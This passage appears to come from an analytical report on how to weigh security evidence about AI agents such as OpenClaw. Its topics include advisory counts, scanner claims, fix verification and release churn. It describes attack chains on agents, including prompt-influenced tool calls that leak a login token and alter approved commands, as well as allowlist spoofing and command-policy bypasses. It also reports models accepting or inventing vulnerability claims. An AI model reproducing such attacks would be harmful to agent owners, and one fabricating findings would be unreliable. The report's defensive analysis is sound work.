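For this reason, public advisories are the wrong data for this estimate. Once the developers fix a flaw, later researchers cannot report it, and a duplicate report may leave no public trace. A single shared credit can greatly change the estimate, as AISLE's table shows. It has 75 credits for 73 advisories because a few advisories credit more than one researcher. If AISLE shared two advisories with other people, the estimated number of flaws in OpenClaw would be 15 × 60 / 2 = 450. If it shared only one, the estimate would be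 15 × 59 / 1 = 885, nearly twice as high.

### When everyone searches with the same tools

The formula also assumes that the teams search independently, so that a flaw one team finds is no easier than other flaws for the second team to find. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* starts from the same assumption, but people who use similar AI tools do not search independently.

Suppose an agent has 100 flaws, but the tools both teams use can detect only 50 of them. The first team finds 40 of those 50, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which leaves out the 50 flaws the tools can't detect. The teams have found 46 different flaws, so they would conclude that 4 remain, when the true number is 54.

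Maintainers describe this sort of overlap. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, on "different people finding the same things with the same tools". In an April mailing list post archived by Openwall (2026), Clemens Lang reports that several independent groups using language models had sent in the same issue. Under the formula, so much duplication would suggest that few flaws were left.

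HoF-Bench tests the assumption of independent searching against known vulnerabilities. When the models received a short briefing on each component, all ten found the same 21 of the 95 vulnerabilities and missed the same 11. If they had searched independently at the same success rates, the expected number found by all ten would have been about 0.2, and the number missed by all ten about 0.03. Every model found some of the same flaws easy and some of the same flaws hard. Nine of the 11 that they all missed were in C code.

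None of the ten was a frontier model, and stronger models probably miss fewer vulnerabilities. But AISLE's AI system originally found all 95 vulnerabilities in the benchmark, so the benchmark contains none that the system missed. The models may therefore miss a larger share of vulnerabilities in practice than they did in the benchmark.

Using several different models helps find more flaws, but all of them can still miss the same one. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and software on one production codebase and confirmed 265 separate security flaws. The best combination found 60.4% of them in two runs, and 14.3% of the flaws turned up with only one model. However, every combination first selected suspicious files by matching the same patterns in the text, so all 24 could have missed a flaw in a file that this step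 did not select.

Their results also show that the formula can give far too low a total if an analyst treats two runs of one model as two teams. For the most consistent model, 83% of everything it found appeared in both runs. If two such runs of equal size found 100 different flaws between them, the formula would put the total at about 101. But no model found more than 60.4% of the confirmed flaws in two runs, so the real total would be at least 165.

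Dependence can also make the estimate too high. AISLE's findings were mostly failures to check who was allowed to reach the agent. If a second team had concentrated on the sandbox, the two lists would have shared few findings, and the estimate would have been much too high.

Theodoro (2026) reviews the statistical work on the method in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* and concludes that it needs an assumption about dependence that the data cannot test, so the analyst has to know how the teams worked. The method is most useful when two teams with different techniques, such as a manual review and an automated scan, examine the same frozen version and a third person matches their findings. If both teams used similar AI tools and checked their findings carefully, the result is better read as a rough minimum.

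### What repeated mistakes can show

Suwansathit and colleagues base their main conclusion on what the flaws have in common. They argue that OpenClaw has no single rule for whom and what to trust, and decides this separately in each component and often at each point in the code.

Their best evidence comes from 13 advisories about lists of permitted senders. In each case, an adapter recognised people by a name they could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, anyone could change their display name to "alice" and pass as the permitted user whose account was `alice`. Telegram usernames had a similar weakness, because a stranger can claim a username that its owner has given up. These services also give each account a permanent identifier, but the adapters did not require it. The researchers argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

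Heavy searching weakens this argument less than it weakens one based on a raw count of advisories. A researcher who finds the mistake in one adapter will look for it in the others, which raises the number of advisories about it. But researchers can only find the mistake where it exists, and its presence in so many adapters is good evidence that they had no shared check.

The paper claims more than its analysis supports. Its overview attributes the adapters' 119 advisories partly to "a single recurring root cause", changeable names. The detailed analysis covers only February's 35 advisories and finds that cause in 13. In another 10, an adapter failed to verify that a message really came from the chat service. The remaining 12 concern adapters that leaked credentials or passed hostile text to the model. The paper doesn't break down the 84 later advisories by cause.

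The study also has no comparison group. Other agents' checks may be just as scattered, and a central check has its own risk, because one mistake in it affects every channel. The study supports the claim that scattered checks explain many of OpenClaw's flaws, but it cannot show that OpenClaw is worse than its competitors in this respect.

A common cause helps an analyst predict further flaws, which a total does not. If the adapters lack a shared identity check, the same mistake should recur, and it did. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53823* (2026), a record from June, describes an OpenClaw flaw in which changeable Slack display names could let someone bypass the list of permitted senders. The fix came in version 2026.5.3, after the study's period had ended.

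Vulnerabilities in the command policy have a separate cause. The policy predicts what a command will do from its text, but the shell may interpret that text differently. For example, the policy blocked the dangerous option `--compress-program` but allowed `--compress-prog`, an abbreviation with the same effect. Blocking that abbreviation doesn't fix the general weakness, so an analyst should expect further bypasses.

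A count of advisories also doesn't show when flaws are much worse together than apart. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a three-step attack. An attacker who could influence the model's tool calls made the agent connect to the attacker's server, collected the login token that the agent sent there, and used it to change the list of approved commands. No single component could detect the whole attack. These weaknesses would count as a few moderate or high-severity entries, but together they gave the attacker control of the machine. The title of a later entry in the security company Corgea's listing describes OpenClaw sending Gateway credentials to addresses chosen by the model, which sounds like the same weakness in another place.

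An analyst can use these patterns to decide what to check in the current version. The old advisories about changeable names matter much less if the developers have replaced the separate identity checks with a shared one. Otherwise, a month without a new advisory is weak evidence that no similar flaws remain.

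## How much weight do issue reports, write-ups and code changes bear?

Every advisory begins as a report, and many reports are wrong. OpenClaw's maintainers closed as invalid more than half of the reports they received up to the end of April. Analysts often see a report before the maintainers have ruled on it, or read about it in a blog post, and must work out how thoroughly anyone has checked it.

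### Five states of a report

The curl project makes a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), describes how seven experienced maintainers assess each security report in private. They quickly dismiss most reports and move some to the public tracker as ordinary bugs. If a report might have merit, they question the reporter and try any code that came with it. Only a small fraction of reports turn out to be valid vulnerabilities, and for those the team and the reporter agree on a severity and work out a first patch.

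An outsider can usually place a report in one of five states. The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| State | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | Somebody says there is a flaw | Everything, including whether the code it describes exists |
| Reproduced by someone else | The behaviour is real on at least one other set-up | It may be harmless, or need settings that few people use |
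| Accepted by the maintainers | People who know the code think it breaks a promise | The severity and the affected versions |
| Fixed | The maintainers changed the code in response | The change may be incomplete or unreleased |
| Fix confirmed | Someone else repeated the attack on a named version and it failed | Other routes to the same result, and later versions |

Until someone other than the reporter confirms a finding, it has only been filed. The blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg, who was amused that an AI model's report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities" that only the model itself had confirmed.

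The order is a guide, and some reports don't fit it. When Immersive Labs reported that Claude Code runs commands from later changes to a trusted folder, Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". Anthropic rejected the report but confirmed the behaviour, so a buyer who wants to know what Claude Code does can rely on that exchange as much as on an accepted report.

Searching for security keywords misses many relevant reports and returns many irrelevant ones. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million posts from the GitHub and Hugging Face pages of AI projects. Only about 1% contained a word such as "vulnerability", "security" or "CVE", but a classifier they trained to recognise security problems flagged 14%. They also read 100 random posts with none of those words and judged 18 to be about security. Of 252 Hugging Face discussions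 that did contain a keyword, only 80 concerned a security problem. An analyst searching an agent's tracker should therefore also try plain descriptions of what a user might notice, such as "ran without asking" or "token in log".

### What "closed" can mean

On most trackers, maintainers close an issue when they have fixed it and also when they have refused to. OpenClaw's triage instructions, as copied in skills.sh's *Security Triage*, allow maintainers to close a security report on four grounds:

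- It duplicates an existing advisory or a fixed issue.
- It is wrong about how the released software behaves.
- The security policy puts it out of scope.
- The developers fixed the flaw before any affected release.

Only the second ground means the reporter was mistaken. An out-of-scope report may describe the behaviour accurately, and for a duplicate, the analyst has to find the original. The instructions also forbid closing a report just because the current development code contains a fix. The report has to stay open if the latest release is still affected.

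These rules cover private security reports, and the maintainers may treat ordinary public issues more loosely. OpenClaw also uses a tool, ClawSweeper, to help sort issues and proposed code changes. An analyst should read the last comments and any linked code change to find out who closed an issue and why. If the closure isn't explained, the report still counts only as filed.

An open report may already have been confirmed. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, curl's security team decided to start publicly handling reports that it rates low or medium from 26 October. An open entry in curl's tracker may now describe a vulnerability that the team has already confirmed.

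### Issue 1796 and its 512 findings

In January 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, issue 1796 on its public tracker reported 512 findings, eight of them critical, from an automated scan by the Argus Security Platform. In *Explain OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot/Clawdbot)*, the GitHub user centminmod breaks the total down by tool. Gitleaks, which searches code for passwords and keys, produced 255, overwhelmingly from test data and random identifiers. Semgrep, which looks for suspicious patterns in code, produced 190, some of them from text in the project's change log. Trivy found 20 known flaws in third-party packages, and TruffleHog found eight possible secrets that nobody had verified. These add up to 473, so the remaining 39 presumably came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the AI model that the scan also used.

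Steinberger replied on the issue that some items were "accurate but by design" and others "incorrect or overstated". The project then closed it.

A maintainer has an interest in that answer, so the claim-by-claim check in centminmod's guide is more useful. It names the source file to check, and usually the lines, for six of the eight critical claims. It finds four claims false. For example, the scan reported that two processes could corrupt a login token by renewing it at the same time, but the code locks the token during renewal. Three others are accurate but describe deliberate choices, such as storing login tokens unencrypted in files that only the owner's account can read. The last concerns an option, off by default and meant for developers, to skip signature checks on incoming web requests. The guide concludes that none of the eight is a vulnerability.

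That verdict is mostly convincing because anyone can check it against the files. But "none of eight" is too generous to OpenClaw in a few places. Restricting a file to the owner's account keeps out other users of the computer, but not an agent that runs shell commands as the owner. Someone worried about prompt injection needs to know that the tokens are there, whether or not the developers intended it.

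The guide's reasoning about another claim is weak. It dismisses a warning about path traversal, where an attacker uses a file path to get out of the intended folder, partly because the code passes paths through `path.resolve()`. That function works out where a path leads but doesn't stop it from leading outside the intended folder. The guide's better reason is that the names in question come from the owner's own settings, not from strangers.

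Steinberger's answer was also probably too broad. He wrote that OpenClaw verified signatures by default on webhooks, which are web requests that another service sends to report an event. Suwansathit and colleagues describe later advisories involving two telephone services. OpenClaw lacked a check on requests from Telnyx, and an exception let some requests supposedly from Twilio skip the check. OpenClaw's documentation had called the Twilio exception "less secure". The scan's specific finding about signatures was poor, but it concerned OpenClaw's voice-call code, which was roughly the right area.

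In a Medium article from the same month, Saad Khalid claimed to have found eight critical "zero-days", flaws previously unknown to the developers. *Second security audit (Medium article)*, another page of centminmod's guide, finds none of them exploitable as described. Khalid claimed, for instance, that an attacker could use the command for viewing logs to read other files, but that command doesn't accept a file name. He also warned that an attacker could set environment variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes a program load extra code when it starts. The guide calls this overstated because the attack needed human approval and local access. Still, the Gateway had no list of forbidden variables, and the developers soon added one.

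An exaggerated report can therefore be worth reading for the places it names. The number in its headline is worth almost nothing.

### How the scan became a "Kaspersky audit"

The number spread much further than the check did. On 10 February, *Don’t get pinched* (2026), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, reported that an audit in late January had found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical. Kaspersky did not claim to have done the audit, and the sentence links to a post in a Facebook group. The two figures, the month and the agent's old name all match issue 1796, so the source is almost certainly the same scan.

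Later writers attributed the 512 unchecked scanner results to Kaspersky, a well-known security company. Claw Times reports that in March the review site Comparitech cited a Kaspersky audit with 512 security issues. *OpenClaw's 512 Vulnerabilities*, a post by NexGenData, also attributes the audit to Kaspersky, presents the results as vulnerabilities, and treats them as a lesson in how not to build an agent.

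An analyst can trace a repeated claim to its source in a few minutes. An unusual number, such as 512, is easy to search for, and the analyst can then follow each article's links back to a description of who did the work, with what tools and on which version. If the links end at a social media post, the analyst can look for an older page with the same figures. Articles that lead back to the same scan count as one piece of evidence, however many there are and however respected their publishers.

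Comparing the nouns used at each step also helps. Most of the exaggeration came from Kaspersky changing the scan's "findings" to "vulnerabilities".

### Checking an advisory against the code change

Advisories for open-source agents often link to the code change that fixed the flaw. The change shows which lines the developers removed and added, so an analyst can check the advisory's explanation without running anything. Suwansathit and colleagues print the code for two of the 13 OpenClaw flaws in which an adapter recognised permitted senders by a name the senders could change.

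One of them, GHSA-r5h9, concerns Nextcloud Talk. In plain words, the old check worked like this:

```
If the sender's ID is on the list, allow the message.
If the sender's display name is on the list, allow the message.
Otherwise, refuse it.
```

The fix removes the middle rule. The check no longer receives the display name, and the developers edited the three places in the code that used to supply it.

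The code change corroborates the advisory well. The removed lines contain the old rule, which would have let in anyone who picked the right display name. The code also shows that listing people by their permanent IDs was not enough to protect an owner, because the program also compared display names with that list.

The code shows that the developers matched senders by name on purpose, because the old function reported whether it had recognised a sender by "id" or by "name". The fix removes "name" as a possible result, so the TypeScript compiler will now report an error wherever other code still expects it.

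The Telegram flaw, GHSA-mj5r, left clearer evidence in the code. OpenClaw accepted either a sender's permanent account number or their username. One of its automated tests for group chats had a title beginning "allows group messages from senders in allowFrom (by username)" and passed if the program handled such a message once. The fix changed the start of the title to "blocks group messages" and the expected number of messages handled from one to zero.

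A rewritten test is strong evidence because it records both the behavior the developers originally intended and the behavior they intend now. Before the fix, the test passed because the developers had written it to expect the flawed behavior, so "all tests pass" does not mean that software is secure. If a project publishes its automated test results, the analyst can check whether the new version passed, which is still desk assessment.

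The Telegram fix came with a repair tool, `openclaw doctor --fix`, which replaces each listed username with the matching account number so that permitted people do not lose access. The tool looks up whichever Telegram account holds each username when the owner runs it. If a stranger had already claimed an abandoned username, the tool would presumably put the stranger's number on the list and make the mistake permanent, so an owner should check the numbers it writes.

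Reading these changes cannot show that the developers fixed every path. The rewritten Telegram test covers group messages, so an analyst would have to trace direct messages separately. The compiler catches code that relied on the deleted answer, but it would miss an adapter that compares names in its own way. The Slack flaw from June, which also let people past the list through changeable display names, was in a different adapter. Searching the code for "username" helps, but it may miss the same value stored under another name.

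The analyst also needs to confirm that the change is in the release under assessment, because developers often merge a fix days before they publish it. A later version can undo a fix, as happened when Claude Code's startup flaw returned after Anthropic had corrected it. An analyst relying on reading alone could defensibly conclude that the change removes the described flaw from a named function as of a named version.

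### What AI changed about reports

Until language models made them easy to write, detailed reports were some evidence of a real flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines a report about curl that invented the supposedly faulty function, the crash and the debugging session. A reader could have found that the function didn't exist by searching the code, but would have needed to run curl to disprove the crash. The curl project stopped paying rewards for reports at the start of February 2026.

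The reports then improved. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that he was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate, and that their quality was much higher. In October, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used open-source projects, describe the same change in etn.se's *New problem*. Dismissing a report because a model wrote it now relies on experience that is nearly a year old.

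The usual error now is about what a bug means for security. In early November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that examines important open-source projects, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says came with code to reproduce them and often with patches. The scanner rated 44 of them low and one medium. The results on daniel.haxx.se are the best figures available on this kind of report:

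| Curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real bugs, but only five were vulnerabilities. Following the advice in the completely wrong finding would have introduced the flaw it warned about. About 43% of ordinary reports earlier in the year had been "just a bug". Stenberg notes that curl's definition of a vulnerability has also become somewhat stricter, which explains part of the difference.

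Curl's percentages won't carry over exactly to an agent. Researchers have searched curl for decades, so a young project such as OpenClaw probably has more undiscovered serious flaws. But OpenClaw's trust model also excludes more behavior from counting as a vulnerability. Steinberger's examples of bad reports include "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE". RCE is remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run code on a machine from elsewhere. The reporter described the behavior correctly but didn't understand that the agent is meant to run commands.

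Maintainers who took part in Patch the Planet, a joint project of Trail of Bits and OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, had a similar experience. Trail of Bits quotes one who says other AI-written reports are typically right about a bug but "almost always wrong about the security model". Human engineers reviewed the project's own reports first. Of 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, 472 (23%) have led to a patch that the maintainers accepted. Most of the other 77% are waiting for someone to write a patch, so they shouldn't be counted as false alarms. Trail of Bits labels these waiting issues "confirmed" but doesn't say who confirmed them.

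### Models as readers of the evidence

An analyst with hundreds of reports to read will be tempted to give them to a model. centminmod's guide compares how five models handled issue 1796 and the Medium article, using the guide's own check of the code as the standard for correct answers.

| Model | Issue 1796 | Medium article |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | All verdicts matched | All verdicts matched |
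| GPT-5.2, in Copilot | Accurate | One minor error |
| GLM 4.7 | Mostly accurate | Discussed claims that the article does not contain |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Accepted a false claim | Accepted three claims without checking |
| Kimi K2.5 | Accepted all eight critical claims | Accepted several claims and the advice not to use the agent |

This comparison is weak evidence for ranking models. It covers 16 claims, and newer models have replaced all five tested. The answer key may also not be independent, because the guide refers readers to Opus 4.5's analysis for the full details, and Opus 4.5 had the perfect score. The comparison is more useful as a record of how models fail. Some repeated a confidently worded report as fact, and one discussed a vulnerability that wasn't in the report. In a subtler case, the code cited in the guide's own remark about `path.resolve()` is real but doesn't support the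 verdict.

The OSS-Scanner figures are stronger because curl's maintainers judged every finding. They suggest that a model can be trusted more to identify bugs than to judge whether they matter for security. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance, and that a project's security documentation can sharply reduce false alarms. The documentation from PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, was especially effective.

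That remedy has a drawback when the software is an agent. A model that has read OpenClaw's trust model will probably stop reporting that the agent runs commands. It may also dismiss a prompt injection attack because the developers exclude it, even though that may be the attack the user most needs to know about. It is safer to ask separately whether the behaviour is real, whether it breaks one of the developers' promises, and whether it would hurt this user. The model should give the file, version and conditions for each answer, and a person should open the file to check.

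A model's failure to find flaws is weak evidence that none exist. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had found nothing more to report in curl. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that AISLE's system produced 29 reports shortly afterwards and that six flaws received CVEs.

### What security vendors gain from findings

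Fort's article is also an advertisement. It appeared on AISLE's website and presents the six CVEs as a victory over two much larger companies. AISLE would have had little reason to write about a contest it lost. The article is good evidence that curl contained those flaws, but poor evidence that AISLE's system is generally better than its rivals'.

The flaws AISLE found in curl are credible because curl's maintainers had no reason to flatter the company. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits AISLE with 35 published CVEs over about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. The nine testimonials Trail of Bits selected all praise its work, so they are weak evidence of how satisfied maintainers are in general. The remark that other AI-written reports misjudge a project's security model also flatters the firm by contrast, but Stenberg independently describes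 the same problem.

Kaspersky probably had a more ordinary, commercial interest. It sells security products, so it benefits when readers worry, and a large number makes a better heading than a discussion of scanner settings.

Developers have the opposite interest. On his blog, Steinberger complains that the security industry "rewards disclosure, not repair". The criticism is fair, but he also benefits when readers discount disclosures. A maintainer's acceptance of a report is therefore usually reliable, since it brings the maintainers work and some embarrassment. A rejection brings them little of either, so an analyst should look for the reason behind it and, where the code is public, check that reason against the code.

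## How long does the evidence stay true when new versions arrive every few days?

Maintainers confirm a fix for a particular version, and OpenClaw's developers often release another within days. Each new release can make a statement about "the current version" false.

Statements about an old version also become outdated as people find more flaws in it. By early May 2026, the page *openclaw@2026.3.28* in security company Snyk's database of package vulnerabilities listed more than 40 flaws in that late-March version, at least three of them critical. An analyst who wrote in March that the version had no known critical flaws may have been right at the time, but the statement was wrong by May, even though the files had not changed.

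### How often new versions appear

OpenClaw's *Release notes* lists nine releases in September 2026, ten in October and three in the first 22 days of November. Releases averaged one every 3.2 days across September and October, then slowed to about one a week in November.

In mid-February the developers worked even faster, releasing four versions in about three days. OpenClaw's *chore(release): update appcast for 2026.2.15* (2026), a copy of the feed that the Mac app checks for updates, dates version 2026.2.12 to 13 February and version 2026.2.15 to 16 February, with two versions in between.

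The release notes for OpenClaw 2026.2.12 have seven entries labelled "Security", and those for 2026.2.13, a day later, have ten. Both versions changed defaults. Version 2026.2.12 began treating web content as untrusted by default, and 2026.2.13 stopped accepting a public internet address in place of a login token for one feature. Someone who described the defaults on 12 February would have needed to check them again two days later.

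Dated release pages show how often an agent is updated more reliably than version numbers do, because developers skip numbers. OpenClaw's test versions numbered 2026.7.2 became 2026.8.1, for example, so it never released a version 2026.7.2. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.193 by the time Manifold Security published its Git findings in September, but that would mean 193 releases since 2.1.0 only if Anthropic had used every number. To compare how often two agents are updated, an analyst has to count dated releases over the same months and count only one kind of release for each.

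### Stable, beta and extended-stable versions

OpenClaw's users do not all receive the same software on the same day. OpenClaw's *Release policy* describes four lines that an owner can follow.

| Line | What the owner gets | How quickly evidence about it can age |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The regular release | Within days |
| Beta | A candidate for the next stable release | Within days, and it may differ from stable |
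| Extended-stable | An older month's version with later fixes added | More slowly, for about a month |
| Dev | The newest code, still in development | With any code change |

OpenClaw does not yet offer long-term support (LTS), in which developers keep fixing an old version for years without adding features. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* introduces the extended-stable line as a step towards it. The first extended-stable version, 2026.6.33, is the regular version 2026.6.11 with security and reliability fixes from later releases. The developers support each extended-stable line until the next one comes out, for at least one month.

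OpenClaw's extended-stable line suits an analyst assessing the software for a company, because its features and defaults should change little during the assessment, but somebody has to install the fixes manually. According to OpenClaw's *Release channels*, an extended-stable installation can show that an update exists but never applies it automatically.

A new stable release may also contain known flaws. Under OpenClaw's release policy, a known vulnerability in a third-party package it uses never delays a release. The developers record the vulnerability and ship the fix later, and only known malware in a package stops publication. Snyk's list of flaws for version 2026.3.28 leaves out those in third-party packages, so an analyst has to look them up separately.

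Under the policy, the developers never replace a published version, and every fix gets a new number. A statement about the package for version 2026.9.6 therefore always refers to the same files. The developers may still improve the release notes after publication.

### Six dates for one flaw

An analyst can easily confuse six dates: when the developers introduced a flaw, when they fixed it in the code, when they released the fix, when somebody published a record, when a particular owner installed the fix, and when the analyst read the record.

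These dates can be far apart, as they were for the timing flaw in OpenClaw's hooks, which could in principle let an attacker work out a secret token. The flaw has two CVEs, and the table uses the dates for the second, CVE-2026-28475.

| Event | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers introduce the flaw | Unknown |
| Developers fix it in the code | By 13 February |
| Version 2026.2.12 comes out | 13 February |
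| Version 2026.2.13 comes out | 14 February |
| The flaw becomes public, according to the CVE record | 15 February |
| The advisory appears in GitHub's central database | 2 March |
| The CVE record appears | 5 March |
| An owner installs a fixed version | Different for every owner |
| An analyst reads the record | Different for every analyst |

The release date is the first one to check. GCVE shows 2026.2.13 as the first fixed version in the CVE record. The update feed dates that version to 14 February, though its number could be read as 13 February. In OpenClaw's current numbering, the last part of a version number counts releases within the month, not days. The CVE record appeared on 5 March, 19 days after version 2026.2.13. The fix had come out one version earlier, on 13 February, so the delay was 20 days. These dates are for the Mac app, and the npm package may have appeared slightly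 earlier or later.

During those 20 days, a scanner that relied on CVEs could not report the flaw. Owners who updated promptly were already safe from it. Attackers could learn of the flaw before the CVE appeared, because the release notes of 13 February list a new "constant-time secret comparison" for webhook tokens. Anyone who understands the term could infer that older versions compared tokens unsafely.

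The delay also limits what an analyst can conclude from a search that finds no flaws. If 20 days were typical, a search of the CVE list on 1 March would miss most of the flaws that the developers had fixed since about 9 February. The 20-day figure comes from one flaw and may not be typical, but an analyst who needs a better figure can repeat the calculation for 20 or 30 recent records. CVE records also keep changing after they appear. CISA added its assessment to this flaw's record on 9 March, and the NVD last modified its entry on 17 June.

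Only the owner's machine records when an update was installed. The statement "OpenClaw fixed this in February" is true, but a company laptop that nobody has updated since January does not have the fix.

### How affected-version ranges go wrong

Most readers and nearly all scanners use the affected-version range to tell whether a flaw affects an installation. The maintainers of an open-source project usually write this range when they draft the advisory. They normally know the upper end, which is the first release with the fix. The lower end is harder to determine because someone has to search the code history for the change that introduced the flaw.

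Maintainers often skip the search for the first affected version. For the token flaw, OSV records the lower end of the affected range as 0, with a note that the first affected version is unknown and that all previous versions count as affected. Of the first 41 flaws on Snyk's page for version 2026.3.28, only three have a lower end. The other 38 ranges cover every earlier version, including any from before the faulty code existed.

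This is a sensible way to err, since a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary update and a missed flaw may do much more harm. But it distorts comparisons between versions, because an old version seems to have every flaw found later, even flaws in features it never had. An analyst should therefore not use a scanner's total to show how much worse an old version is.

The upper end of the affected version range can also be wrong, and the advisory behind CVE-2026-28475 shows how one mistake can cause two opposite errors. GCVE's copy of the advisory gives the fixed version as 2026.2.12 in the text but 2026.2.13 in the machine-readable range. The likely reason is that its title belongs to a different flaw, the one about secrets written to disk.

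The release notes for 2026.2.12 list the token fix and thank the person credited in the advisory. The notes for 2026.2.13 list a fix for the secrets flaw, which affected settings files where the owner had written a placeholder such as `${VAR}` to keep a password out of the file. When OpenClaw saved the file, it could replace the placeholder with the password itself. The advisory's title and machine-readable range therefore fit the secrets flaw, while its text fits the token flaw.

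If an owner runs version 2026.2.12, a scanner that uses the machine-readable range will give a false alarm about the token flaw, which this version has already fixed. If the same owner reads the title about secrets and then finds "patched" beside 2026.2.12 in the text, the owner will wrongly conclude that passwords are safe, because the fix for the secrets came a version later. Updating also won't necessarily remove a password that OpenClaw has already written to the file, so the owner should look for one and replace it.

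The same mistakes appear in other databases. VulnCheck's CVE record and the NVD's entry both give 2026.2.13 as the first version without the token flaw, and the NVD had marked its entry as analysed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28475* (2026) combines the title about secrets with the description of the token flaw. These entries probably all come from the one advisory, so the independent evidence is the release notes and the flaw's other CVE, for which GCVE shows the correct range of affected versions.

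#### When a higher number is not newer code

A scanner compares version numbers, so even a correct version range works only if higher numbers contain newer code. That isn't always true of OpenClaw's extended-stable line. Version 2026.6.33 is based on 2026.6.11, not on any regular release numbered between them.

Suppose the developers fix a flaw in the regular version 2026.6.12 but forget to copy the fix into the extended-stable version 2026.6.33. If the advisory gives the affected range as "before 2026.6.12", a scanner will clear 2026.6.33 because 33 is more than 12, although that version still has the flaw. Now suppose they fix another flaw in 2026.7.1 and do copy the fix into 2026.6.34. If the range is "before 2026.7.1", a scanner will flag 2026.6.34 although it has the fix. The maintainers can avoid both errors by listing a separate range for each release line.

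Corrections cause a similar problem. OpenClaw's developers may follow version 2026.9.6 with a correction numbered 2026.9.6-1. Under semantic versioning, the usual convention for ordering npm packages, a hyphen marks a test version that came before the final one. A scanner that follows this convention would place the correction before the version it corrects. If the correction fixed a flaw and the advisory gave the affected range as "before 2026.9.6-1", the scanner would report the faulty 2026.9.6 as unaffected.

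### A simple model of ageing

Suppose that each new release has a probability *p* of changing the part of the software that a statement describes. The chance that *n* releases in a row leave that part alone is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each release has a 2% chance (*p*) of invalidating a statement, the statement has about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of remaining valid through 40 releases. At OpenClaw's pace in September and October, 40 releases take about 128 days.

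The result depends heavily on *p*, as this table shows. The values of *p* are illustrative, and the times assume one release every 3.2 days.

| Chance of a change per release | Untouched after 10 releases | Untouched after 40 releases | Time until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 92% | About three years |
| 2% | 82% | 45% | About 110 days |
| 10% | 35% | 1.5% | About three weeks |

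A verdict usually depends on several statements at once. Suppose it needs five, and each independently has a 2% risk of being affected by any given release. Each statement then has about a 45% chance of being unaffected after 40 releases, and the chance that all five are unaffected is 0.45^5, or just under 2%. The verdict may still be right by then, but somebody should have rechecked it.

#### What the model assumes

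The model treats every release as equally risky and independent of the last, but developers work in bursts. The two February releases, with 17 security entries between them, probably changed more of OpenClaw's protections than several of the small repair releases in autumn. Version 2.0 moved all stored conversations into a database in a single step. After a release like that, an analyst should recheck everything the release might have changed, regardless of the formula's result.

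The model also counts a statement as no longer true after any change to the relevant part. This tends to make the formula too pessimistic, because many changes, such as tidying the code, leave the statement true. The formula can also be too optimistic, because a change elsewhere may make the statement false. For example, if developers add a tool that writes files without using an existing permission check, the check may no longer protect those files even though its own code is unchanged.

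With an open-source agent, an analyst can estimate *p* from past releases. If 3 of the last 60 releases changed the file that contains the sender check, *p* is about 5% for that file. Even if none of them changed it, the upper 95% confidence limit on *p* is still about 5%. At that rate, the chance that the file stays unchanged through another 40 releases is only 13%.

#### Why findings about design last longer

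A finding about one function can become false as soon as one developer rewrites that function. A finding about design usually describes something that many parts of the program share and users rely on, so changing it takes more work and the developers are likely to announce the change.

In May, OpenClaw documented a folder in which it kept each conversation as a `.jsonl` file, and warned that any program with access to the disk could read them. OpenClaw has since moved the conversations to a database, so the description of the folder is out of date. The warning is probably still true, because the database is also a file on the owner's disk. An analyst who had recorded only the folder and file type would have had to start again after the move, while a quick check would have been enough for one who had recorded who can read the conversations.

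OpenClaw's default of letting an agent run host commands without approval has also lasted. It appears in the documentation from May, September and November, and there were dozens of releases over that period.

A fix can also leave the flawed behaviour available as an optional setting. Several chat adapters used to recognise permitted senders by names that the senders could change. By May, OpenClaw's documentation listed an option called `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` for eight chat services, including Discord, Slack and Microsoft Teams. The claim that OpenClaw no longer matches senders by name may therefore be true of a default installation but false of one where this option is turned on.

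### When the documentation changes

Developers revise security pages as well as code, so a link does not preserve what an analyst read. OpenClaw's page on its trust model changed noticeably between May and September 2026.

In May, the description of OpenClaw opened with a "single-user, personal-assistant model". By September, OpenClaw supported "a single operator or a mutually trusting team". A small company that had rejected the agent in May because of that opening sentence would have had reason to reconsider it in September.

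The change was smaller than the new wording suggests. Further down the May page, the developers already accepted an agent shared by one company team, provided that its members trusted each other and used it only for business. They advised such a team to give the agent a dedicated machine and separate accounts. The developers seem mainly to have moved this case from the body of the page to the top. Comparing two versions of a policy therefore requires reading the details as well as the opening lines.

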